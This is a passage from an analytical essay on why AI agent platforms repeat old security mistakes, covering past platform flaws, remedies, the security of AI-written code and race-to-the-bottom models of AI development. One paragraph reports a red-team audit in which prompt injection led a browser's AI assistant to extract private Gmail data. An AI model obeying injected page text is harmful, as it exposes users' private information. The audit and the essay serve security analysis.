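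Google responded in 2016, four years after the study and eight after the first Android phone. A new version of Android let developers relax the check only in test versions of their apps, using a settings file and no custom code. Google also began to keep new apps and updates out of its Play store if they contained the best-known unsafe code. This should have had a large effect, since most Android users get their apps there.

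Google's safeguards worked less well than expected. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge et al., 2021) reports vulnerable certificate-checking code in 5,511 of 15,000 recently published apps. Some of that code may never run, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 8% from 2012. The researchers also tried to publish deliberately vulnerable apps, and Google's review did not reliably stop them. Of the apps that used the new settings file to change the defaults, 89% weakened their security.

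### Connected devices and open databases

In the 2010s, manufacturers put cameras, video recorders and home routers online in large numbers. Many products shipped with the same username and password in every unit, and sometimes the owner could not change them. In 2013 an anonymous researcher published a survey of the internet, run illegally from about 420,000 devices with empty or default passwords, which gave manufacturers a warning three years before the Mirai botnet.

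Mirai was a program that used a list of about 60 factory logins to break into such devices and add them to a botnet, a group of hijacked machines under one person's control. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) estimates that the botnet held 600,000 devices at its peak in late 2016. That October, its operators flooded Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, with traffic, and much of the American public lost access to Twitter, Netflix and other services for part of a day.

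Databases had a similar problem. Developers liked MongoDB because it was easy to set up, but by default it didn't require a login. Some versions also listened on every network connection. A 2015 internet scan found about 30,000 MongoDB databases open to anyone. In January 2017, attackers began deleting the contents of exposed databases and leaving ransom notes, and they reached more than 27,000 databases within about two weeks. Many victims who paid got nothing back, because the attackers had kept no copy.

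At the end of 2017, eight years after its first release, MongoDB changed the default for every edition so that a new database accepts connections only from its own machine. Its main Linux packages had used this safer setting since 2014, but a new default does little for people who installed the product earlier and never revisited their settings. In 2020 another attacker left ransom notes on almost 23,000 MongoDB databases. The standard Docker image still overrides the default and listens on every network interface, as Bifrost's did.

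For devices, the change came through law. Since January 2020, California has required that a connected device have its own password or make the owner set one before first use. Britain banned universal default passwords in April 2024, and the EU has also passed legislation. The first of these rules took effect more than three years after Mirai and about seven after the anonymous survey. The rules apply to new products, so millions of older cameras remain in use. Nobody has published a good before-and-after measurement of the rules' effect. Botnets descended from Mirai's published code were still launching record-breaking floods of traffic in 2025, though many now rely on unpatched software as well as passwords.

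### Which remedies worked

Every kind of remedy had some effect in one place and little in another.

| Remedy | Where it helped | Where it was present with little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Changed default | Windows firewall from 2004, new MongoDB installations from 2017 | Android's certificate check, which developers turned off |
| Safer library | Google's internal code | Prepared statements wherever the old method still worked |
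| Gatekeeper | Google Play, for the best-known unsafe code | Google Play, for slightly different unsafe code |
| Costly attack | Blaster, which led directly to a new firewall setting | The mass SQL injection attacks of the late 2000s |
| Law | New devices in California and Britain, probably | Devices already sold |
| Patch | Computers that updated automatically | All three Windows worms |

The most successful changes moved a decision from many people to a few. Microsoft could turn on a firewall for 100 million owners who had never heard of it. A small team at Google made a choice about database queries that thousands of programmers would otherwise have made individually. Microsoft's reason, given in *Improving Resiliency with Windows XP Service Pack 2*, was that customers often ignored security features for fear that "something might break".

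A damaging attack seems to improve security when the party it harms can also change the product. Blaster embarrassed Microsoft, which controlled Windows. The SQL injection attacks of the late 2000s hit half a million websites, each with its own code and developers, so no single company could fix them. Mirai infected cameras whose owners mostly did not know that anything was wrong.

Agent platforms fall between these cases. Cloud suppliers can change a default for everyone, while Langflow and OpenClaw depend on users to update. Tool servers are most like the web of 2005 because thousands of small authors write them, but most of those authors build on the same few MCP developer kits. Those kits are probably the best place for a change like Google's.

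### How far the parallel with agents goes

Security specialists have been comparing AI to the 1990s since at least the Black Hat conference of August 2025. SC Media's *Sloppy AI defenses take cybersecurity back to the 1990s, researchers say* (2025) quotes Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents: "It's the '90s all over again." Wendy Nather of 1Password said there that a new group of people was making the mistakes her own generation had made. In Mastercard (2026), the company's deputy security chief, Alissa Abdullah, spoke of companies that race to be first with AI while old problems remain.

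Unmitigated Risk's *Talent Isn’t a Security Strategy*, by an engineer who worked on Microsoft's Internet Explorer in the 1990s, describes how ActiveX let websites use components written for use inside Windows. One component could change which certificates a computer trusted, and the main protection was a prompt asking the user to approve it. ServiceNow made a similar mistake with its older chatbot interface, and its confirmation prompt gave no better protection.

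Blake Crosley's *The Agent Stack Has a 1998 Problem* (2026) compares agents with PHP, the language behind much of the early web. From 1998, PHP by default let a visitor's request set variables inside the program, so a stranger could sometimes change a value that the developer assumed was safe. The project reversed that default in April 2002, four years later. Langflow's automatic login is similar. Its maintainers turned it off by default 18 months after the product's first serious flaw became public, which is slow for a settings change but faster than PHP or Windows.

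Three conditions are supposedly new with agents, and they hold up to different degrees.

**The knowledge existed from the start.** This is true of agent platforms, but it was mostly true of earlier platforms too. Programmers knew about buffer overflows before Code Red and about default passwords before Mirai. Agent developers also have ready-made remedies, such as login libraries, prepared statements and a public catalogue of mistakes. *We've Been Here Before and We Knew It Was Coming*, an essay by the security vendor Upwind, concludes that the industry has forgotten nothing and that the market rewards speed. *Security Economics* (Anderson, 2012) similarly attributes the insecurity of Windows to Microsoft's need to attract developers. The record supports at least Upwind's first claim. Microsoft learned the lesson about defaults more publicly than any other company, yet in 2026 it still disclosed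 several missing logins in its AI products.

**The software has broad authority.** Crosley contrasts an agent, which may have keys to a user's email, code and cloud accounts, with a 1998 web application, where an attacker got one database. The contrast fits web applications better than Windows, since Code Red and Blaster could take over the whole machine. With an agent, though, the damage goes further beyond the machine. In 2001, the owner of an infected computer could erase it and start again, but the owner of a compromised agent also has to replace every key it held and find out what the attacker did with them.

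**The clearest change is that attackers now arrive within hours.** Code Red came a month after its flaw became public and Slammer six months after, while the first attempts on Langflow and PraisonAI came within a day. Slammer took 10 minutes to spread once somebody had written it. Now both the wait for an attack and the time it takes to spread could be short. The change applies mainly to popular targets, because VulnCheck found a much longer median delay across all software. Monthly updates would have protected an owner from Slammer, but they are too slow to protect the owner of an exposed Langflow server.

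Slammer also suggests that agent platforms may be large enough to attract a worm. Moore and colleagues calculated that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour, so less popular software was no longer safe. By one estimate in March 2026, more than 15,000 OpenClaw installations were vulnerable to a known remote code execution flaw.

Some differences favor defenders, including the speed of cloud repairs. Mikko Hypponen, who has studied malicious software since 1991, argued in an August 2025 speech that AI was one of the few fields where defenders were ahead of attackers. IT Brew's *At Black Hat, security pros say defenders have AI edge against adversaries* (2025) mentions a test in which AI models found 15 previously unknown flaws in 188 large open-source projects. Thirteen months after Hypponen's speech, attackers' agents found the MONAI Label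 flaw, which suggests both sides now have such tools.

### The objection that the examples are selected

Examples picked because they went badly can't show how often platform shifts go badly. Windows worms, SQL injection and Mirai are famous because of the damage they did. A shift that went well produced no famous attack, so people at security conferences don't compare AI to it.

The iPhone is a counterexample. From the opening of its App Store in 2008, Apple reviewed apps before publishing them and kept each one in its own sandbox, and the iPhone never had a mass worm like Blaster. The first known iPhone worm, in 2009, spread only among phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions and installed a remote login program without changing its default password. iPhone apps still had old flaws such as certificate-checking mistakes, but Apple's strict control prevented mass worms from the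 beginning. It also gave users less freedom to install what they liked, and many people want that freedom with agents too.

Even in the shifts that went badly, failure was far from universal. Fahl and colleagues found no suspicious certificate code in 92% of the Android apps they examined, and WhiteHat found no SQL injection in four out of five websites, though about nine in ten had at least one serious flaw. The figures for these shifts can't be used to judge whether agents are doing better or worse than Windows did, because they measure different things. Code Red's 359,000 is a count of infected machines, Android's 8% is the share of apps with risky code, and Mirai's 600,000 is the number of devices under one botnet's control.

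A fair test of the pattern would list the major platforms in advance, including game consoles, cloud servers and payment terminals, and then measure how often known flaws appeared in each during its first five years. Nobody seems to have done this. Crosley expects agents to have their own Code Red before they develop a security culture. That may happen, but until someone runs such a test, the history is weak support for the forecast, because four bad cases don't show how likely it is.

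The objection matters less for the lessons about remedies. Those lessons concern whether a new default reduces a flaw that is already widespread, as these flaws now are on agent platforms. The main doubt is that attacks might have declined for other reasons, a point Maiffret raised about the Windows firewall. Other causes are less likely to explain Google's results with SQL injection, because the flaw almost vanished where programmers could no longer write it and remained common in software where they could.

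## Is competitive haste the cause?

Competitive haste probably contributed to these flaws, but nobody has measured how much. There is better evidence for a related cause, the wish to make a product easy to start using. A team that wants quick adoption may leave out a login even when it has time to add one. Langflow's maintainers kept automatic login on by default for 18 months after the product's first serious flaw became public, which looks more like a wish for convenience than a shortage of time.

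### Five explanations

The table sets out five common explanations for the flaws and what each one predicts.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to reach the market first | Makers with close rivals skip checks they know about and add them once they have users | The same flaws in products that face no race |
| Newcomers without security training | New, small teams make these mistakes and experienced firms seldom do | The same flaws at firms with large security staffs |
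| Products whose function is to run code | Ordinary mistakes do unusual damage, whoever makes them | Equally severe flaws in similar products that run no code |
| AI-written code that people barely read | AI tools produce more flaws than people do on the same task | The same flaws, equally often, in code written without AI |
| More searching | Counts rise because more people look, even if the software stays the same | A rise that remains when the searching effort is constant |

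Several of these causes can apply to one product. A startup racing a rival may hire people with no security training and let AI write most of its code. If the product then ships without a login, the flaw alone doesn't show which of those choices mattered.

More searching can explain why advisories multiplied in 2026, but not why the flaws existed. Searching has a large effect on the counts. According to Epoch AI (2026), notable organizations published about 2,500 high-severity and critical CVEs in July 2026, about five times the monthly record from before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills. A missing login is so damaging on an agent platform because the platform can run code, but that doesn't explain why nobody added the login. Haste, inexperience and AI-written code remain possible causes of the mistakes.

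### Anderson's argument

The best-known argument that market pressure produces insecure software is a quarter of a century old. Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad engineering. For software platforms the argument runs as follows:

1. A platform is worth more to each user when more people use it. Developers write programs for the popular platform, and those programs attract more users.
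2. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, so makers that compete only on price end up earning very little. They need a position that rivals can't easily take.
3. Customers who have built on a platform find it costly to leave. Anderson cites a result from economics that a maker's customers are worth, in total, what it would cost them all to switch.
4. Together, these effects tend to produce one dominant firm, so it pays to arrive early. The attitude "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is then rational.
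5. To win, the maker has to please the developers who write programs for the platform, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most programs ran with administrator rights, so the controls often did nothing.
6. Buyers can't judge security, so they won't pay extra for it.
7. Other people bear much of the harm when security fails.

The sixth step relies on the economist George Akerlof's model of the used car market. Suppose a town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who might get either will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars remain on sale, and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a company that can't see whether a gateway checks its callers has no reason to pay more for one that does. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security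 Economics*, add that the maker often doesn't know how secure its own software is either.

Anderson's evidence for the seventh step comes from cash machines. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to refund it or prove the customer wrong. British banks could usually blame the customer. They spent more on security than American banks but still suffered more fraud, apparently because their staff had little reason to take complaints seriously.

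Anderson and Moore also describe how vendors start with minimal protection and, once they dominate the market, add security in a form that makes it harder for customers to leave.

Some of this fits agent platforms well. The first version of MCP left login rules out of the core protocol, and four later revisions added them as the protocol spread. PraisonAI's quick-start instructions produced a server with no login, which made a developer's first hour easier. TrendAI found that a "verified" badge on a tool server gave users almost no information about how many issues it had, so buyers do seem unable to judge security.

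Anderson's model fits other cases less well. OpenClaw and PraisonAI are free, and OpenClaw began as one person's weekend project, so the profits central to the model were at most a distant prospect. Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation, which makes it less likely that the aim was to lock customers in. MCP also began as a tool for local connections, which could explain its missing login without competitive haste.

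Anderson's argument shows that a firm can gain by shipping insecure software, but not that any particular missing login came from such a calculation, since a developer who forgot to add one would leave the same gap.

### The case for shipping first

If shipping early is rational for the maker, it may also be reasonable for everyone else, because most new products fail and attackers have little reason to target a product that nobody uses.

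Suppose a developer builds ten experimental agent products, of which one will find users. Securing a product takes six weeks before launch or twelve weeks afterward, when there are users to migrate. Securing all ten before launch takes 60 weeks, and nine-tenths of that work is wasted. Securing only the successful one after launch takes 12 weeks. These numbers are invented, but waiting takes less work as long as most products fail and late repairs don't take enormously longer than early ones.

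Some evidence supports this view. MongoDB went public in October 2017, nine months after attackers began wiping databases that its customers had left open. Meta bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in March 2026, a few weeks after researchers found its whole database exposed. Neither company seems to have suffered much for its early choices. Also, most published flaws never lead to a known attack. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports only one confirmed attack by August on a flaw that Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found.

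A weakness of the argument for shipping early is that it treats security as one large job. Isolating each user's code takes weeks, and a small team can reasonably postpone it. Generating a fresh secret for each installation, or requiring a login unless the user turns it off, takes perhaps two days, or 20 working days across ten products. This work is easiest before launch, when there are no existing users whose setups it could break. The argument therefore justifies postponing the slower protections, but most of the flaws in ServiceNow, PraisonAI and Bifrost involved the quick ones.

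It also assumes that makers will have time to act once a product succeeds. Joos reports that the median wait before a first attack has fallen from 120 days to 80 in a year. For popular agent software, it can be a few hours. OpenClaw went from modest attention to 100,000 stars within weeks. Failed products can also remain online. Attackers entered a university network through MONAI Label, which had not had a release since 2024.

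A maker also cannot count on finding every flaw later. Anderson gives the example of a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to show up. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, so there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would need ten times as much testing, but the argument holds either way.) One solution is to make a single change that removes many bugs at once. For missing logins, one such change is a check that every request must pass, which is easiest to add at the start.

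The people harmed may not be the ones who made the choice. In the example, the developer saves 48 weeks, while the customers whose records are in the connected database bear the risk.

### What surveys can tell

Surveys generally support the haste explanation, but companies that sell security tend to pay for them.

In a 2024 survey on generative AI by IBM's research institute and Amazon Web Services, 82% of executives said secure and trustworthy AI was essential to their business, yet 69% said innovation took precedence over security. They reported that only 24% of their current projects included any security component. Both sponsors sell security services for AI, and IBM also owns Langflow.

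IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches, based on research by the Ponemon Institute, covers 600 organizations that had suffered a breach. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper access controls for AI. The 97% figure alone is not strong evidence that missing controls cause breaches, because the headline doesn't include how many organizations without an AI breach also lacked controls. If that share were also 97%, the figure would do little to link missing controls to breaches.

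The World Economic Forum's annual survey with the consulting firm Accenture is less alarming. The share of organizations with a process for checking the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. Accenture sells security consulting too, so it had no obvious reason to report an improvement. If the trend is real, buyers became more careful in the same months that researchers were finding hundreds of flaws.

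Nearly all security chiefs worry about AI-written code, and about a third still rely on people reading it before launch, according to a June 2026 survey reported in *The AI coding boom is creating security headaches for organizations* (Udinmwen, 2026). The vendor Salt Security appears to be behind the survey.

These surveys mostly asked organizations that use AI, not the makers of agent platforms. The respondents often work in security, where it is normal to feel that colleagues are moving too fast, and they might have said the same about cloud computing in 2012. None of the surveys connects an organization's answers to the flaws in its software. They show that many companies believe they are hurrying, which is a reason to take the explanation seriously, but they don't show that hurrying caused the flaws.

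### What makers did before and after launch

Before launching its browser Comet in July 2025, the AI search company Perplexity hired the security company Trail of Bits to test the browser's AI assistant by attacking it, which a company that cared only about speed would presumably not have done. Trail of Bits mapped which parts of the system trusted which others, then tried prompt injection. Four techniques got the assistant to extract private information from a user's Gmail account.

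On July 25, about two weeks after the launch, the rival browser maker Brave told Perplexity that text on a web page could still direct the assistant. Perplexity's first fix was incomplete. Trail of Bits published its findings in February 2026, so outsiders can't easily compare the browser before and after the audit.

The audit is evidence against the idea that AI companies skip security work altogether, but the launch shows that a company may do the work and still release a product with a serious weakness. More time might not have helped much, because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection. For this weakness, the choice was whether to release such a product at all. When OpenAI released its own browser, Atlas, in October 2025, its security chief called prompt injection a "frontier, unsolved security problem".

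By contrast, an auditor could find a missing login in an afternoon, and a developer could fix it within days. No pre-launch audit of Langflow, PraisonAI, Paperclip or Bifrost seems to be public. If nobody audited them, the reason could be haste, lack of money or a belief that nobody would expose the product to the internet.

In their own statements, makers express more pride in speed than fear of rivals. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told an interviewer in January 2026, "I ship code I don't read." The head of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, said in late 2025 that the tool had written all of his contributions to it, according to *VibeGuard* (2026). Neither said that competition forced this on them, but that isn't strong evidence against competitive haste, since few people would publicly admit to skipping a safety check to beat a competitor.

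The speed of repair suggests that difficulty was rarely the problem. ServiceNow replaced its shared secret within a week of hearing about it. Defaults such as Langflow's automatic login took far longer to change, and Bifrost's maintainers appear to have blocked individual functions without changing the default. This pattern is consistent with makers protecting ease of use.

Slow repair is common elsewhere too. Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security Report* (2026) covers applications of all kinds that have been in use for at least a year. It finds that 49% have security debt, meaning flaws left unrepaired for more than a year, up from 42%. A long delay at an agent platform is therefore weak evidence of anything specific to AI.

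Inexperience does not easily explain why Microsoft, ServiceNow and IBM, which all have large security staffs, made the same errors as small projects. Haste could explain their errors, since big firms were also rushing to add agents, and the security chief who must approve a launch may have little power to delay it.

But large firms make these mistakes where there is no visible race. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, lists a 2026 Cisco advisory about a fixed credential in firewall management software, next to a KEV entry for the flaw. It also lists a login bypass in N-able's remote management software that remained open because the first patch, like Langflow's early fixes, was incomplete. Neither product is an AI agent platform. Nobody has shown that these flaws occur more often in agent platforms than in other software, which would be necessary to blame them on haste.

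### How secure is code that AI writes?

*VibeGuard* describes "vibe coding" as programming by telling an AI in ordinary language what the program should do, accepting the generated code without close inspection, and handing any errors back to the AI. If this produces insecure code, it could explain why old flaws appear in new products. It could also explain why haste matters, since vibe coding saves so much time.

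The longest-running test of the code itself comes from Veracode, a company that sells code-scanning tools. The test gives language models programming tasks in Python, JavaScript, Java and C# (80 tasks, according to Veracode 2025) without mentioning security, and checks each answer for one of four flaws. The average pass rate was 55% in the first report, in July 2025, which Veracode announced as flaws in 45% of cases. It was still about 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in July 2026. In October 2026 it rose to 62%, which Veracode (2026) called the first meaningful gain since 2025.

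That gain is smaller than it looks. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) compares the results by type of flaw. The July figures come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026).

| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 | What the safe version requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% | Choosing a modern method |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% | Using a standard way to write the query |
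| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% | Using a standard function that neutralizes text |
| Log injection (outside text that corrupts a program's records) | 12% | 12.6% | Following outside text through the whole program |

The average of the four types rose about one point, from 49% to 50%, while the headline average rose six. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the rise may come from the choice of models. Vonk could not reconcile the 62% with the breakdowns, and the July report has the same problem. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) gives an average of 51% for models built for coding and 52% for general-purpose models, yet 56% overall. An overall average can't be higher than the averages of both groups, so the figures must cover different sets of models or weight the tasks differently.

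The record is also uncertain. Veracode announced in October that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol had reached 73%, beating a previous high of 68%, but in November 2025 it had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. Each of the 80 tasks is worth 1.25 points, so the best score barely moved in a year. Progress is clearer for particular makers. Anthropic's best score rose from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the October 2025 test to 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 a year later.

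A second test covered fewer models but also checked whether the code worked. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that Ilya Kabanov gave four models 200 tasks from two established sets. The models produced working code in 83% to 95% of cases, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of the answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was designed to provoke. Checkmarx, which sells security testing, paid for the study and says it did not influence the design or the conclusions.

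These tests establish that models often write insecure code when nobody mentions security. Three things limit what they show about agent platforms:

- Veracode tests raw models. In practice, an agent may run tests or a scanner on its own code, and a person may review it.
- Veracode's four flaws don't include missing logins, missing permission checks or hardcoded credentials, which did much of the damage on agent platforms.
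- Neither test reports how human programmers do on the same tasks. If people also fail 40% of them, AI changes how much code has the flaws but not how often they appear.

A few experiments have compared people programming with and without an AI assistant. In 2022, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford gave 47 people security-related programming tasks. Those with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Gustavo Sandoval and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which 58 students wrote a small program in C. The students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than the others. These experiments can show cause because the researchers controlled who got an assistant. But they used models that are now several generations old, and the assistants only suggested code, whereas current agents write whole programs.

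### Tracing CVEs back to AI tools

Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab works from the other end. It starts with published flaws and looks for those that an AI tool introduced. Vibe Security Radar, its public tracker, does this in several steps:

1. It collects advisories from public databases and finds the code change that fixed each flaw.
2. It looks up which earlier change had introduced the faulty lines, using the history that the Git system keeps.
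3. It checks that earlier change for traces of any of 40 AI coding tools, such as a note naming the tool as co-author.
4. A language model reads the fix and the earlier change and judges whether the AI-written code really caused the flaw.

By March 24, 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* had found 78 such flaws since May 2025, 43 of them rated high or critical. One, in code that Claude Code had helped write, let people without an account become administrators of MyTube, a video program. The monthly count rose from six in January to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*.

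The lab scanned 46,831 advisories, of which 24%, or about 11,200, had a fix it could examine. The 78 are only 0.7% of those. The true number is certainly higher, because the method only catches code that carries a signature. Some tools, including OpenAI's Codex command-line program, leave no trace by default (*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026). A common way of combining changes in Git also erases the traces. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to detect AI-written changes that have no signature. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be about 7% of the flaws with a known fix.

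A low share doesn't prove that AI code is safe either. Many flaws published in early 2026 were in code that people wrote years earlier, before AI coding tools were in wide use. A fair comparison would track flaws for several years in all the code that people and AI tools wrote in the same month.

The rise from six to 35 has several possible causes. The least likely, given the test results, is that AI tools write worse code than before. More people may be using the tools, more tools may be signing the code they write, or researchers may be searching harder. Hanqing Zhao, who works on the tracker, says in Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* that "everyone is using these tools now". Wider use alone would raise the count, even if AI-written code were as good as any other.

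Evidence on leaked passwords and keys has the same problem. Pixee's *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week* reports that GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, counted 28.65 million on public GitHub pages in 2025, and that changes made with AI help leaked passwords and keys at about twice the usual rate. The AI tools may have copied them into the code. But people who use AI tools may also be newer to programming, or may work more often on projects that need keys for outside services, and either would produce the same figure.

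*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) comes closer to showing cause. The researchers collected AI-written changes from more than 6,000 projects, scanned the code immediately before and after each change, and tracked whether each new problem survived. This separates the problems the AI added from those already there. It doesn't show whether a person making the same change would have added fewer problems, and the results include the scanners' false alarms.

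Anderson and Moore note that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, while finding its flaws depends on the combined effort of all its testers. AI coding tools let many more people contribute to a project, which makes a careless contribution more likely, but they also add greatly to the total testing effort. With AI, people may therefore be both introducing and finding flaws in agent platforms faster than they did in older software.

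### Moltbook and the apps built with Lovable

Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026, as a social network where AI agents post and people watch. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he had not written any of its code. Three days after it opened, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read and change its database. The database held about 1.5 million login tokens for agents, about 35,000 email addresses, and private messages between agents, a few of which contained keys to other services. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing from Wiz.

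Moltbook used Supabase, a hosted database service that web pages can access directly with a public key. Publishing that key is normal and safe as long as the database has rules that limit which records each visitor may see. Moltbook had no such rules, so the flaw was a missing authorization check, an old kind of security bug.

Lovable turns a plain-language description into a working web application, often using Supabase as its backend. In spring 2025 Matt Palmer, an engineer at the rival company Replit, and a colleague checked 1,645 applications from Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them (10%), outsiders could reach data because the access rules were missing or too weak (CVE-2025-48757). Lovable added a security scan that checked whether rules existed, but not whether they worked. It disputes the CVE, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data.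 Anyscale made a similar argument about Ray, but Ray's operators are mostly engineers, while Lovable advertises to people who can't program and probably don't know that access rules exist.

An older case suggests caution in treating these two cases as strong evidence against AI-written code. In 2018 the mobile security company Appthority examined 28,502 phone apps that used Firebase, a similar database service from Google, and found that 3,046 of them (11%) kept data in databases open to anyone. People wrote those apps before AI coding tools existed. This figure and the earlier one come from different services and tests, so the near match is partly luck. Still, it suggests that the cause may lie mostly in services that let a web page reach the database directly and leave the access rules to the developer.

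AI could still make this worse, because AI tools create tables with code. When Lovable and Moltbook launched, Supabase turned on its protection by default for tables created in its visual editor, but not for tables created with code. Users of AI tools therefore got the unsafe default more often than people who used the editor. If that is the main mechanism, changing Supabase's default would help more than a better model or a slower launch.

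Deng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited a broader set of 200 public applications that people had built with Claude Code or Lovable. The audit found 1,186 flaws, about six per application, and 91% of the applications had at least one. Two-thirds of the flaws were high or critical in severity, mostly in access control, injection and login checks. Better instructions to the AI reduced the number of flaws but did not eliminate them.

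A flaw rate of 91% is normal for software. Veracode's report on ordinary software found flaws in 93.5% of applications, and WhiteHat found serious ones in about nine out of ten websites in the 2000s. These figures don't show that vibe-coded applications are as safe as others, because an audit and an automated scan don't measure the same thing.

The kinds of flaw may matter more than the share. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a research survey, identifies the central risk as the growing authority of AI agents and the limited oversight of what they do. A packaging mistake at Anthropic, which accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in March 2026, illustrates how far that authority can reach. *VibeGuard* places the fault in the packaging settings, which vibe coders also tend to delegate, rather than in the application's code. Anthropic attributed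 the leak to human error. Neither account shows whether more time or closer reading would have caught the mistake.

### A study that could decide

An experiment could separate most of these causes. Researchers would ask 80 small teams to build the same simple agent gateway from a description that never mentions a login. They would randomly assign each team a deadline of two or six weeks, access or no access to AI coding tools, and a starter kit with the login turned on or off, making eight groups of ten teams. Auditors who didn't know each team's conditions would then spend the same time on each product, looking for missing logins, shared secrets and injection flaws.

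If 24 of the 40 rushed teams and 12 of the 40 unhurried ones shipped without a login, haste would clearly be a cause. If the deadline made little difference but almost every team kept the starter kit's settings, defaults would matter more than time. Smaller effects would be hard to detect, since telling a 60% failure rate from a 50% one would take nearly 400 teams in each group. The researchers could also recruit both security specialists and beginners to test the effect of training. An experimental deadline can't fully imitate the fear of losing a market, so the result might understate the effect of competition.

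Company records could supply the missing evidence. Many large firms log when a product went through security review, who approved it and whether anyone waived a requirement to meet a launch date. Comparing flaws in launches with and without a waiver would show whether rushed products are less secure than others made by the same firm with the same staff and tools. Managers may waive reviews mainly for products they consider harmless, though, which could skew the comparison. No AI company appears to have published such records, and the ones that disclosed missing logins in 2026 have mostly described which check was absent without explaining how the product shipped without it.

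## What do these bugs say about a race between AI developers?

These bugs alone are weak evidence about a race between AI developers. They show that some companies leave out cheap, well-known precautions, sometimes for a long time, and that their customers bear most of the risk. The larger fear about an AI race is that the companies building the most powerful models will neglect the work that keeps those models safe. Most of the flawed products came from other companies, which could usually fix them afterward. Comparing the two problems is still useful because it shows which parts of the race argument apply to ordinary software and which remedies could work for both.

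### The argument for a race to the bottom

Suppose two companies are building similar AI products. Each can take full precautions or cut them to release sooner. The table gives invented scores for how well each company does, with the first company's score listed first.

| | Second company careful | Second company careless |
|---|---|---|
| First company careful | 3 and 3 | 0 and 4 |
| First company careless | 4 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

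The first company does better by being careless whether the second is careful (4 instead of 3) or careless (1 instead of 0). The second company faces the same choice, so both end up careless with a score of 1, although each would score 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build AI far more capable than people, presumably between the US and China, would probably shorten the time for safety research and draw money away from it. The race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. Officials might even accept a double-digit risk of losing control of the AI rather than fall behind.

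In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the situation that advocates of racing describe is a prisoner's dilemma, but argue that racing brings smaller benefits than its advocates expect and makes the rival more likely to race too.

### A model with numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the argument, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

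1. Each team has a capability, a number that chance decides.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions hold it back. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.
5. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a team gets 1 minus its enmity. A team with enmity 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

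Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.2 ahead. The leader would like to take full precautions, but the other team can overtake it by choosing a safety level slightly more than 0.2 lower. If enmity is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team can win with a safety level of about 0.4, which is worth about 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the trailing team overtakes.

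If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 instead, the trailing team would have to go down to 0.2 to win, and winning that way is worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the trailing team gains nothing by overtaking. Above 0.4, it would gain by overtaking, so 0.4 is the highest level the leader can choose and stay ahead. In general, Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%.

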